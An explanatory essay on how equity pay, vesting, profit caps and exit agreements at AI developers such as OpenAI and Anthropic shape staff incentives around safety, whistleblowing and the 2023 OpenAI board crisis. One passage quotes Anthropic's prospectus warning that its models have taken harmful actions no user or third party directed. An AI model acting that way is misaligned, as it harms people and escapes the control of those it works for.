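# Executive equity and pay structures for safe AI development

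## How pay shapes decisions about risk

AI developers, the companies that train and release their own frontier AI models, pay their staff largely in company equity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay both engineers and managers this way. Equity pay is common in business because it gives employees a reason to make the company more valuable. But at an AI developer, some of these employees also help decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and delaying or withholding a model tends to lower the value of their equity. The practical question is whether a company can structure its pay so that employees lose less money by being cautious, or even gain some.

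### The parts of a pay package

Suppose an engineer joins a developer worth $100 billion, with one billion shares worth $100 each. She gets a salary of $300,000, which does not depend on the share price, and a bonus of up to $50,000 if her team meets its target for the year. The bonus rewards whatever the target measures, so if the target is a launch date, she earns nothing extra for finding a flaw that postpones the launch.

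The largest part of her package is a grant of 20,000 restricted stock units (RSUs), worth $2 million at today's share price. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets stated conditions, usually staying at the company for a set time. Vesting is the schedule on which the award becomes the employee's own. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes the schedule common among technology companies, which runs for four years with a one-year "cliff" before anything vests. On that schedule, she gets no shares if she leaves after 11 months, but she has 5,000 after 12 months, 10,000 after two years, and all 20,000 after four years.

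A private company can also make RSUs conditional on a public listing. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required both four years of service and a listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Under such terms, an engineer could work all four years and still receive nothing from her RSUs until the company's registration with the US securities regulator took effect. Every holder therefore has a reason to want the company to go public soon.

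Some staff receive stock options instead. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose the engineer held 20,000 options with a strike price of $100. If the share price rises from $100 to $150, she can gain $50 per share, or $1 million in total, by exercising them. If it falls to $60, she leaves them unused. Her 20,000 RSUs would have lost $800,000 in that fall, while the gain from exercising the options would still be zero, as it was at $100.

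Deferral means paying an award years after the work it rewards. For example, a company might hold an executive's 2026 bonus until 2029. If it learns in 2028 that she concealed a failed safety test, it can reduce or cancel the unpaid bonus, which is called malus. If it had paid her in 2026, it would need a clawback, which means taking back money or shares she already has. Malus is easier to carry out because the company still holds the money, whereas she may have spent a paid bonus or may fight the demand in court.

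Ordinary four-year vesting rewards an executive for staying at the company, so it differs from deferred pay. Unless her contract includes a malus clause, which lets the company reduce or cancel unvested shares, a bad decision in her first year reduces the value of the shares that vest in her fourth only if it lowers the share price.

Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. According to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, OpenAI's staff can in practice sell only at organised sales called tender offers, such as the one in October 2025, when current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock. Anthropic held one in April 2026 at about $25.91 a share, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported. If the engineer sells 5,000 shares at a tender offer, she no longer gains or loses when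 their value changes. Frequent tender offers therefore shorten the time that equity ties her pay to the results of her work, even when the vesting schedule looks long.

### What AI developers pay

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. TechSpot traces the number to data that OpenAI shared with investors, and Quartz describes those data as projections, so the figure is less reliable than audited accounts. It is still reasonably consistent with them. At that average, stock pay would total $6 billion, or 46% of the $13 billion in audited 2025 revenue reported by Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. Fore and TechSpot also report a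 46% share. Technology companies preparing to go public have typically spent about 6% of revenue on stock pay. OpenAI's average award was 34 times the usual level at such companies, after adjusting for inflation.

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) puts total staff costs at £258 million. Dagens PS calculates an average of just under £791,000 in salary and just over £1.5 million in shares per employee, though the share figure is the cost the company booked, not cash employees received. The average package had roughly doubled in a year, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). The London office includes sales and government-affairs staff as well as researchers, so the average probably understates researchers' pay.

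Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) at $83 a share in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculated that outstanding options and RSUs were worth nearly $44 million at that price for each of 5,300 employees. Subtracting what staff must pay to exercise their options, $2.91 a share on average, brings this to about $43 million. The figure covers every outstanding award from every year, valued at the IPO price, rather than one year's pay, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's $1.5 million. It also doesn't represent a typical employee's holdings. The company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of the current staff joined after that, most of them presumably too late for the cheapest options.

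Anthropic's accounts also don't allow a clean yearly comparison, because the stock pay it recorded, $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, leaves out RSUs that depended on the listing. As of June 2026, the company still had $26.8 billion of expense from existing stock awards to record over the coming years, including $23.7 billion for RSUs.

Competition has pushed these sums up. TechSpot reported that Meta offered some senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. OpenAI responded with one-time bonuses for research and engineering staff, some worth several million dollars, according to CTech. It also dropped a rule that new employees wait six months before any equity vests. Quartz compares the bidding to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would save money if they all held back, but any company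 that held back alone would risk losing staff. A company that wanted to attach safety conditions to its equity would face the same pressure, because an award it can cancel is worth less to a recruit than the same award without conditions, which a rival can offer.

At this scale, equity outweighs everything else in the package. If holding back a model lowers the share price by 10%, the hypothetical engineer loses $200,000 on her grant, or two-thirds of her annual salary.

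### The gap between managers and shareholders

Shareholders own a company but rely on managers to run it. Managers know more about the business than shareholders do, and their interests may differ. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal (here the shareholders) cannot fully observe what the agent (the manager) does or knows, and so cannot just order the right decision. The standard remedy is to pay the agent in equity, though how well this works depends on the kind of equity.

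Suppose the developer worth $100 billion has two models ready and must decide separately whether to release each one. If it holds a model back, the developer's value stays at $100 billion.

| | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Average change for shareholders | Average gain on options struck at today's value | Expected external harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | $110bn (probability 0.6) | $80bn (probability 0.4) | −$2bn | +$6bn | none |
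| Release B | $110bn (probability 0.98) | $0 (probability 0.02) | +$7.8bn | +$9.8bn | $20bn |

Release A would lose shareholders $2 billion on average, because the company's average value afterwards is 0.6 × $110 billion plus 0.4 × $80 billion, or $98 billion, compared with $100 billion today. Options over the whole company, struck at today's value, would pay $10 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average gain of $6 billion. The engineer would therefore oppose the release if she held 20,000 shares, which would lose $40,000 on average, but favour it if she held 20,000 options, which would gain $120,000.

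Pay is convex when an executive gains more from good outcomes than they lose from bad ones. Stock options are the standard example. A bonus for launching on time is also convex, because it cannot fall below zero.

The strike price matters a good deal here. An option struck at $3 on a $100 share is worth $97 to exercise, and Release A would change that to either $107 or $77. The holder loses $2 on average, exactly as a shareholder does. Anthropic's outstanding options, with their average strike price of $2.91 against an IPO price of $83, are mostly of this sort. The distortion in Release A belongs to options granted recently, at or near the current price, and it fades as the share price climbs away from the strike. (The example also looks only at what an option pays on exercise. A real option with years left to run has some value even if the price has not moved, which makes the gain from gambling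 smaller than $6 billion.)

Managers can also take too little risk. A shareholder with small stakes in many companies loses little if one fails, but an executive whose job and most of whose wealth are tied to a single company may turn down risks that the shareholders would like her to take. Boards have often granted options to encourage executives to take more risk. Corporate finance researchers have done extensive empirical work on how much executives respond to them.

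### The gap between shareholders and the public

Release B looks excellent to the owners because it raises the company's average value to $107.8 billion. Shareholders and staff have no conflict here, since the engineer's 20,000 shares also gain $156,000 on average. But suppose that failure also does $1,000 billion of external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither owners nor staff. At a 2% chance of failure, the expected external harm is $20 billion, well over twice the shareholders' expected gain.

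Shareholders generally cannot lose more than their shares, because limited liability protects their other property. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release that would earn its shareholders $10 billion if it succeeds, but would wipe out the company and cause $1,000 billion in harm to others if it fails. A court might hold the company responsible, but the company could not pay damages that large. Shareholders therefore weigh a gain of $10 billion against a loss of $100 billion, and they expect to profit from the release as long as the chance of failure is below about 9%. Including the harm to others lowers the break-even chance to about 0.9%. Any release with a risk between those two figures is good for shareholders but bad for the world as a whole. Doubling the harm to $2,000 billion would roughly halve the acceptable risk for the world without changing the shareholders'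 9% threshold.

Shareholders and staff are also members of the public, but each bears only a very small part of the harm. If $1,000 billion of damage were spread evenly over eight billion people, each would lose $125. A 2% chance of that loss has an expected cost to the engineer of $2.50, against her expected gain of $156,000. Smaller harms do affect the share price, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so share ownership already discourages many careless releases. It stops working when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. The example also leaves out benefits to outsiders. A model that helped to cure diseases might do far more good than its developer could charge for, and then shareholders would be too cautious.

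In the first risk factor in its prospectus, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic warns that its models have taken, and may again take, "harmful actions that no user or third party directed." Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. This duty applies to the company's decisions but doesn't change what an employee's shares pay, which still depends only on the share price.

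The usual penalties don't help much with Release B either. If the company fails completely, the engineer's unvested shares are already worthless, so cancelling them takes nothing from her. A clawback could recover the money she made at an earlier tender offer, but nothing more. Her grant is 0.002% of the company. To bear the same share of the external harm as of the company's gains, she would have to lose $20 million in a failure, ten times the original value of the grant. To narrow this gap, pay therefore has to reward care or penalise carelessness before the company fails, which requires someone to be able to measure care.

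### Motives other than money

People at AI developers have motives besides pay. Some joined because they believe the technology is dangerous and want to help make it safer. Others care about their reputation among colleagues, or feel loyal to a team that has worked for months towards a launch, and that loyalty can lead them to keep quiet as easily as to speak up. Infobae reported that an OpenAI safety lead resigned in October 2026, saying that the company's culture was "broken" and that AI companies were not being careful enough.

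Anthropic's seven co-founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledges are some evidence that personal wealth is not their main concern. They are weaker evidence of how the founders would treat a costly delay, because a founder who plans to give her shares to charity may still want them to be worth as much as possible.

OpenAI's decision to delay its listing seems to be a case where conviction and pay favored different choices. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because its safety work had to progress further first, according to Dagens PS. Staff who had been counting on a public market for their shares had to keep waiting, although OpenAI had completed a $7 billion tender offer for employees' shares in August, according to Сарычева in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. Altman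 held no equity in the company as of February 2026.

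## OpenAI's profit caps and the November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI once capped how much its staff and investors could earn from its success. The cap was part of a structure that also gave the company a board independent of shareholders. In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman, then took him back five days later under pressure from investors, Microsoft and nearly all the staff.

### The capped-profit design

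OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, and it wanted to offer recruits something like start-up equity. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees would hold stakes in the partnership, each with a profit cap, a ceiling on what the holder could receive. Any excess would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. If a $10 million investment earned $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million.

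OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. Microsoft was not among the first-round investors, according to Fortune (2019), and press reports later put its cap at about 20 times its investment. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", apparently for new investors. The post also cites reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years and grows sixfold in ten, so a patient investor might never reach it.

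The design also allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the partnership, and those directors could not vote when the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the caps. It wanted to share the wealth from AI widely, and it wanted investors and staff to develop AI in a way that "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability". *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article by Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, quotes this passage. In Weiss's reconstruction of the logic, most people will give up some money to protect the public, but only up to a point, and a cap is supposed to keep the amount they would have to give up below that point.

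### What staff held

An employee's stake was a claim on the partnership's future profits, up to a cap. The 2019 announcement stated the cap multiple for the first investors but not for employees, so it is hard to know how much the caps limited what employees could earn.

The value of these stakes rose quickly. A sale of staff equity to the investment firm Thrive Capital, which closed in February 2024, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives these figures but describes the rise as nearly 300%, when it is 176%. The valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026, as Dagens PS reported, and $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. A stake worth $1 million at the $29 billion valuation would be worth about $43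 million at the latest one, before accounting for substantial dilution from new shares.

An employee who received equity at the $29 billion valuation, with returns capped at ten times its initial value, would reach the cap only when OpenAI was worth about $290 billion. In November 2023 the company was worth far less than that, so the cap would have done little to reduce her financial interest in a higher price. By late 2025 her equity would have passed the cap.

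### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board announced that it had removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. The board had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make a profit. A former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

Altman's dismissal immediately threatened the value of staff equity. Outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy shares from employees, and some considered writing down their own holdings to zero. Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there and promised jobs to OpenAI's employees. Almost all of those employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman.

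The board reinstated Altman after five days, and three of the four directors who had supported his dismissal lost their seats. Elon Musk, an early funder who now runs a rival company, alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had "hand-picked" the new members and that Microsoft had "blessed" them.

An employee with $1 million of equity at the $29 billion valuation had a lot at stake in those five days. Her equity was worth about $2.8 million at the price of the sale that closed three months later, and she could sell some of it. If investors had written the company down to zero, she would have had nothing. She also risked little by threatening to leave. An employee who quits normally gives up her unvested equity, but she loses little if that equity is about to become worthless and another employer has a job waiting.

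### The superstakeholder argument

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to abandon social aims under pressure from the stock market. OpenAI had guarded against that pressure by taking power away from shareholders, but it then gave large equity stakes to its engineers and to Microsoft, neither of which it could replace. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who share the shareholders' interest in profit and can halt the company. While an ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell her shares, OpenAI's engineers could walk out, and Altman once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

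The argument is that superstakeholders had the power to defeat the board and that equity gave them the motive. The evidence that they had the power is strong, because the board had full legal control of the company and still gave way within a week.

Weiss explains why even a board that cared only about the public might do the same. Suppose a product would bring society a net benefit of 5, or 15 with an extra safety feature. An investor threatens to withhold funding, which would close the company, unless the board releases the product immediately. The board will release it without the feature, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the other 10. If the product would instead do net harm of 15, and the feature would only reduce that to 5, the threat would fail because the board would rather let the company close. Directors who believed in OpenAI's mission were therefore in a weak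 position, because letting the company collapse meant giving up the good they expected it to do.

The evidence about motive is much weaker, and the chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened. Equity gave staff a reason to want Altman back, but their power to insist on it came from scarce skills, which they would also have had on a salary. The chapter argues that salaried employees prefer stability to risk, but the sudden dismissal of a chief executive, followed by talk of the company's collapse, threatened stability too. Staff without equity might have signed the same letter to protect their jobs.

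The employees might also have signed out of loyalty. Altman had led the company through its most successful years, and many of them may have believed that its mission depended on him. Weiss notes that founders with strong reputations can hold far more power than their formal positions give them, because investors and employees have tied their own plans to these founders.

The board's silence about its reasons is another possible explanation. The dismissal surprised employees, who could see the damage it was doing to the company but had little idea what it was supposed to prevent. If the directors had a serious safety concern, staff who did not know of it could not weigh it against their loyalty or their money. Once most of a team had signed, refusing would also have meant standing apart from colleagues at a tense moment, while signing had almost no downside.

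These motives are hard to separate because nearly everyone signed the letter. If equity had been decisive, employees with large stakes should have been more likely to sign than recent hires with small ones, but a near-unanimous letter leaves little room for such a difference. Money, loyalty and fear for the company probably all gave staff reasons to sign. Equity is still a problem for a safety-minded board, because it gives staff a financial reason to resist the board on top of any others they may have.

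A company could respond by paying these groups in cash. Start-ups rarely have enough, so the chapter suggests raising money through special kinds of debt. For example, investors could buy bonds that the company would not have to repay if it met its social goals. Shareholders and equity-paid staff would then lose money if the company abandoned those goals. But it would be hard for a company that needs billions to find enough investors willing to lend on these terms.

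### How a cap can count against safety

If staff and investors had reached their caps, they would have had less to gain from a higher share price. Weiss argues that this could also make them less willing to support safety measures. He imagines a start-up, Alpha, owned equally by Romeo and Juliette, who expect to sell it for $100 million. Juliette has no cap, while Romeo must give anything above his cap to a nonprofit.

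Alpha's managers want to add a safety feature that would benefit the public. It has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. On average the feature adds $5 million to the company's value. Both owners must agree to it.

| Owner | Payout without the feature | Payout if the price rises | Payout if the price falls | Average change |
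|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliette, no cap | $50m | $60m | $45m | +$2.5m |
| Romeo, $5m cap | $5m | $5m | $5m | $0 |
| Romeo, $50m cap | $50m | $50m | $45m | −$2.5m |
| Romeo, $500m cap | $50m | $60m | $45m | +$2.5m |

With a $500 million cap, Romeo votes as Juliette does, because the cap is too high to matter. With a $5 million cap, he gets the same payout whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public would lead him to agree. But a $50 million cap equals the payout he already expects, so he gains nothing if the price rises and loses $5 million if it falls. This gives him a financial reason to block a feature that would help both the public and the company.

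A stake near its cap has the opposite effect to convex pay, because Romeo bears the losses and gets none of the gains. This makes him cautious about every gamble, including reckless ones. Shareholders without caps would gain from Release B in the earlier example, despite its 2% chance of destroying a $100 billion developer and doing enormous harm to outsiders. If they had all reached their caps at today's value, they would together lose $2 billion on average and would oppose the release.

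Weiss's result also depends on the safety feature being a gamble, while the alternative is a certain $100 million. Safety measures often work more like insurance. Suppose instead that Alpha has a 90% chance of selling for $110 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth $10 million, which again averages $100 million. A feature that costs $2 million and prevents the accident would guarantee a price of $108 million. Juliette's average payout would rise by $4 million, from $50 million to $54 million. Romeo's payout, which is capped at $50 million, would rise by an average of $4.5 million, from $45.5 million to $50 million. Romeo therefore has a stronger financial reason than Juliette to support the feature.

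A cap near the expected payout discourages safety work whose financial return is uncertain and encourages safety work that mainly prevents disasters. A company also can't easily keep its caps at a chosen distance from that payout. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fortyfold in about three years, so a cap that was irrelevant when an employee joined could have become binding before her equity fully vested.

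Caps also don't limit the money that holders make in other ways. Microsoft could profit from OpenAI by selling it cloud computing and by using its technology early, even if its returns as an investor were capped. Corporate investors like Microsoft are common in the industry. Weiss cites figures showing that deals involving them supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as access to technology. A cap on financial returns has little effect on an investor with mostly strategic aims.

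### How OpenAI dropped the caps

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and, reportedly, to remove at least some caps. Investors had made a $6.6 billion funding round conditional on such a change within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes, which suggests that they expected the caps to cost them money. After objections from critics, including AI researchers and former employees, OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. It still intended to replace its "complex capped-profit structure", which it said had suited a time when a single developer seemed likely to dominate.

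OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns conventional shares in it, and that all stockholders benefit in proportion to their holdings. That wording implies that the caps are gone. Weiss says only that it could be read this way, because critics pointed out in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of any current caps.

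The change matters most if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. Suppose every holder had reached their cap and the company then gained another $1 trillion in value. Under the 2019 design, the nonprofit would have been entitled to all of it. If the foundation instead owns a quarter of ordinary stock, it gains $250 billion and the other holders, including staff, gain $750 billion. Employees who hold stock now gain from every increase in valuation, even beyond the point where a cap might have ended their gains.

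The foundation has a large financial interest of its own. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would cost it about $14 billion on the equity alone. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they would have less to spend on the foundation's charitable work.

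### Altman's own pay

Altman still has no direct equity in OpenAI. In an interview published in October 2026, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called not taking equity a mistake, because most people found it strange and trusted him less for it. He said again later that autumn that he regretted it, and NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* put his salary at about $76,000 a year.

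Altman's position removes one conflict of interest. If he delayed a model and OpenAI's valuation fell by 10%, he would lose almost nothing directly, while his co-founder Greg Brockman, whose stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, would lose about $3 billion. Altman's decision to postpone the public listing is consistent with his having less to lose, but a single decision isn't enough to establish that his pay caused it.

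Even without equity, Altman could have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. His wealth comes largely from other investments, including Reddit, Stripe and the fusion company Helion. Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which he held interests, including Helion and Reddit. If OpenAI's growth increases its demand for electricity, for instance, a supplier that Altman partly owns could benefit. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the listing process to bring closer scrutiny of these dealings.

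Money may not be Altman's main motive. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and he described wanting the most interesting and impactful job in the world. A chief executive with that ambition could favour a fast release without owning any shares. Altman also has to keep employees who do own shares, and who were quick to threaten to leave in 2023.

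## OpenAI's exit agreements and the cost of speaking out

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff protected their equity by threatening to leave together. An employee who left alone was in a much weaker position because, until May 2024, OpenAI's paperwork let it cancel equity she had already earned unless she promised never to criticise the company.

### What leavers had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage of Piper's report that Willison quotes.

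Departing employees had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested "units", OpenAI's name for its equity stakes, according to a termination letter that Hasnain quotes from Vox's follow-up report. Employers often ask for such a release, which is a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. The same report, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* also quotes, describes two cases in which the offer expired after seven days.

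OpenAI had a second way to pressure former staff. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take back former employees' units or stop them from selling. A former employee whom OpenAI shut out of its tender offers might own $1 million of equity and have no way to turn it into cash. Even someone who had kept her units therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

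Employers who want departing employees to stay silent usually pay for it, for example with extra severance, but OpenAI offered only the equity its staff had already earned. Business Insider cites Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Such a threat can deter criticism even if employees doubt the company would carry it out. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example leaves after two years with 10,000 vested shares worth $1 million. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that criticising the company would cost her the shares, speaking out has an expected cost of $200,000.

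### Altman's apology and what OpenAI withdrew

Altman responded the day after the first report. According to The Hindu, he wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He apologised for the provision, which he said he had not known about. OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's units, but this is weak evidence that the provision did no harm, because the company would have had no reason to cancel any if everyone who left signed and kept quiet.

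The documents make Altman's claim of ignorance harder to accept. He signed the equity company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, Business Insider reported, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the termination letter. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. A signature doesn't prove that an executive read every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, stated in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

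OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from the ban on criticism, according to Best of AI's summary of Vox's reporting. Those promises removed the direct threat but did not by themselves guarantee former staff a place in future tender offers.

### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by doing so, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down once the press took up the story. He was then free to tell the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first, a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

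His case shows that at least one person was willing to risk a very large loss. It is little evidence of how many others stayed silent because of the terms, since people who sign a secret agreement and honour it don't appear in the news.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because the companies knew far more about their systems' risks than they had to disclose. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking publicly, they said, and whistleblower laws gave little protection because they covered illegal conduct, while many of the risks came from conduct that was legal.

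The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording seems broad enough to cover excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their vested equity. The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that staff should use such a process, if it existed, before making confidential information public.

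Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI. The four who were still there signed anonymously, as did two who had left, even though OpenAI had already withdrawn its threat to vested equity. Current employees could still lose their jobs and their unvested shares. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder. Altman sat on that committee, so it was not the independent body the letter had asked for.

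### Who can cancel equity, and for what

A company can also use forfeiture to make staff more careful, as banks do when they claw back pay for misconduct. Whether a forfeiture term encourages or discourages honesty depends on what triggers it and who decides whether it applies.

Suppose the engineer discovers that her manager hid a failed safety test and reports him to a regulator. If the company can cancel equity for "conduct harmful to the company", and its executives decide what counts, she could lose her shares while the manager keeps his. If the grounds for cancellation are instead concealing safety results, and people with no stake in the launch decide, she would keep her shares and the manager could lose his.

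She would need both an independent panel and a narrow trigger. A panel would not help her much if the trigger were any breach of confidentiality, because she did breach it. If her manager's allies made the decision, they could use even a narrow trigger against her by deciding that she had "concealed" the result when she waited a week to report it. OpenAI's terms offered neither protection. The trigger was criticism, or even just refusing to promise silence, and the company made the decision itself.

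### Evidence that equity discourages whistleblowing

Equity can discourage staff from speaking up even without a forfeiture term, because bad news tends to lower the share price. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looks for this effect by studying stock options granted to employees below the top executives at companies accused of misstating their accounts. If a company overstates its profits, these employees can gain from the inflated share price until someone exposes the overstatement.

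Call and colleagues started from 784 shareholder class-action lawsuits, according to Posner (2016). Fortune (2017) describes the sample as 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The researchers compared these firms' option grants with grants at firms not accused of misreporting, and with the same firms' grants in other years.

The accused firms granted 14% more options than the comparison firms during the alleged misreporting, and their grants fell by 32% once it stopped. Accused firms that no insider reported had granted options worth an average of 2.44% of their outstanding shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at those that faced a whistleblower.

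Call and colleagues read this pattern as consistent with managers using options to discourage whistleblowing. But their study doesn't show what managers intended, and they could not assign options to firms at random. A company with an inflated share price may grant more options because they look like a cheap way to pay people. Companies that grant options widely may also have more loyal staff, who would be slower to report misconduct anyway. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds, which are the cases where silence worked best. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects", though he also found it intriguing.

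Equity could in principle also encourage whistleblowing. An employee who must hold her shares for years might want a fraud stopped before it grows large enough to ruin the company. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument, but also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that stock free of selling restrictions reduced whistleblowing. If this is because employees can sell unrestricted stock before the fraud becomes public, frequent tender offers could make AI developers' staff less willing to report problems.

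The findings about accounting fraud apply only partly to AI safety. Exposing false accounts almost always lowers the share price, because it shows the company is worth less than investors thought. A warning about a dangerous model may barely move the price, especially if most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The financial reason to keep quiet would then be weaker, but so would any financial reason for shareholders to fix the problem.

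### How vesting changes the cost of leaving

A vesting cliff makes resigning especially costly just before the cliff date. If the engineer becomes worried about a model during her eleventh month at the company, she has a strong reason to say nothing until her first $500,000 of shares vests a few weeks later.

OpenAI removed its vesting cliff in December 2025, so new employees start earning equity on their first day. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, says the previous wait was a year, while CTech put it at six months. Walker thinks OpenAI would rather let someone leave after six months with a lot of money than fail to hire them.

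Safety doesn't seem to have been the reason, but the change does reduce how much money employees lose by leaving early. If the engineer's $2 million grant vests in equal monthly parts from the start, staying for a twelfth month earns her about $42,000 in shares instead of $500,000. But she would also leave after 11 months with about $458,000 of equity, whereas under a cliff she would have left with none. That equity gives her a continuing interest in the share price, and an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could threaten it.

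Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees had to stay for six months before any stock vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His resignation post on X, which had more than 115 million views within about a day, claimed that AI developers' own staff sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

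The size of Coxon's award isn't public. With a grant like the engineer's $2 million, $250,000 would vest at a six-month cliff, so someone leaving at four months would give up $250,000 rather than work two more months. But unlike Kokotajlo, who risked equity he already owned, Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned.

Coxon's warning is more credible in one respect because he left early and gave up money to make it. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could gain if Anthropic lost staff or customers. That equity probably had little influence on his warning, because he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners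 later.

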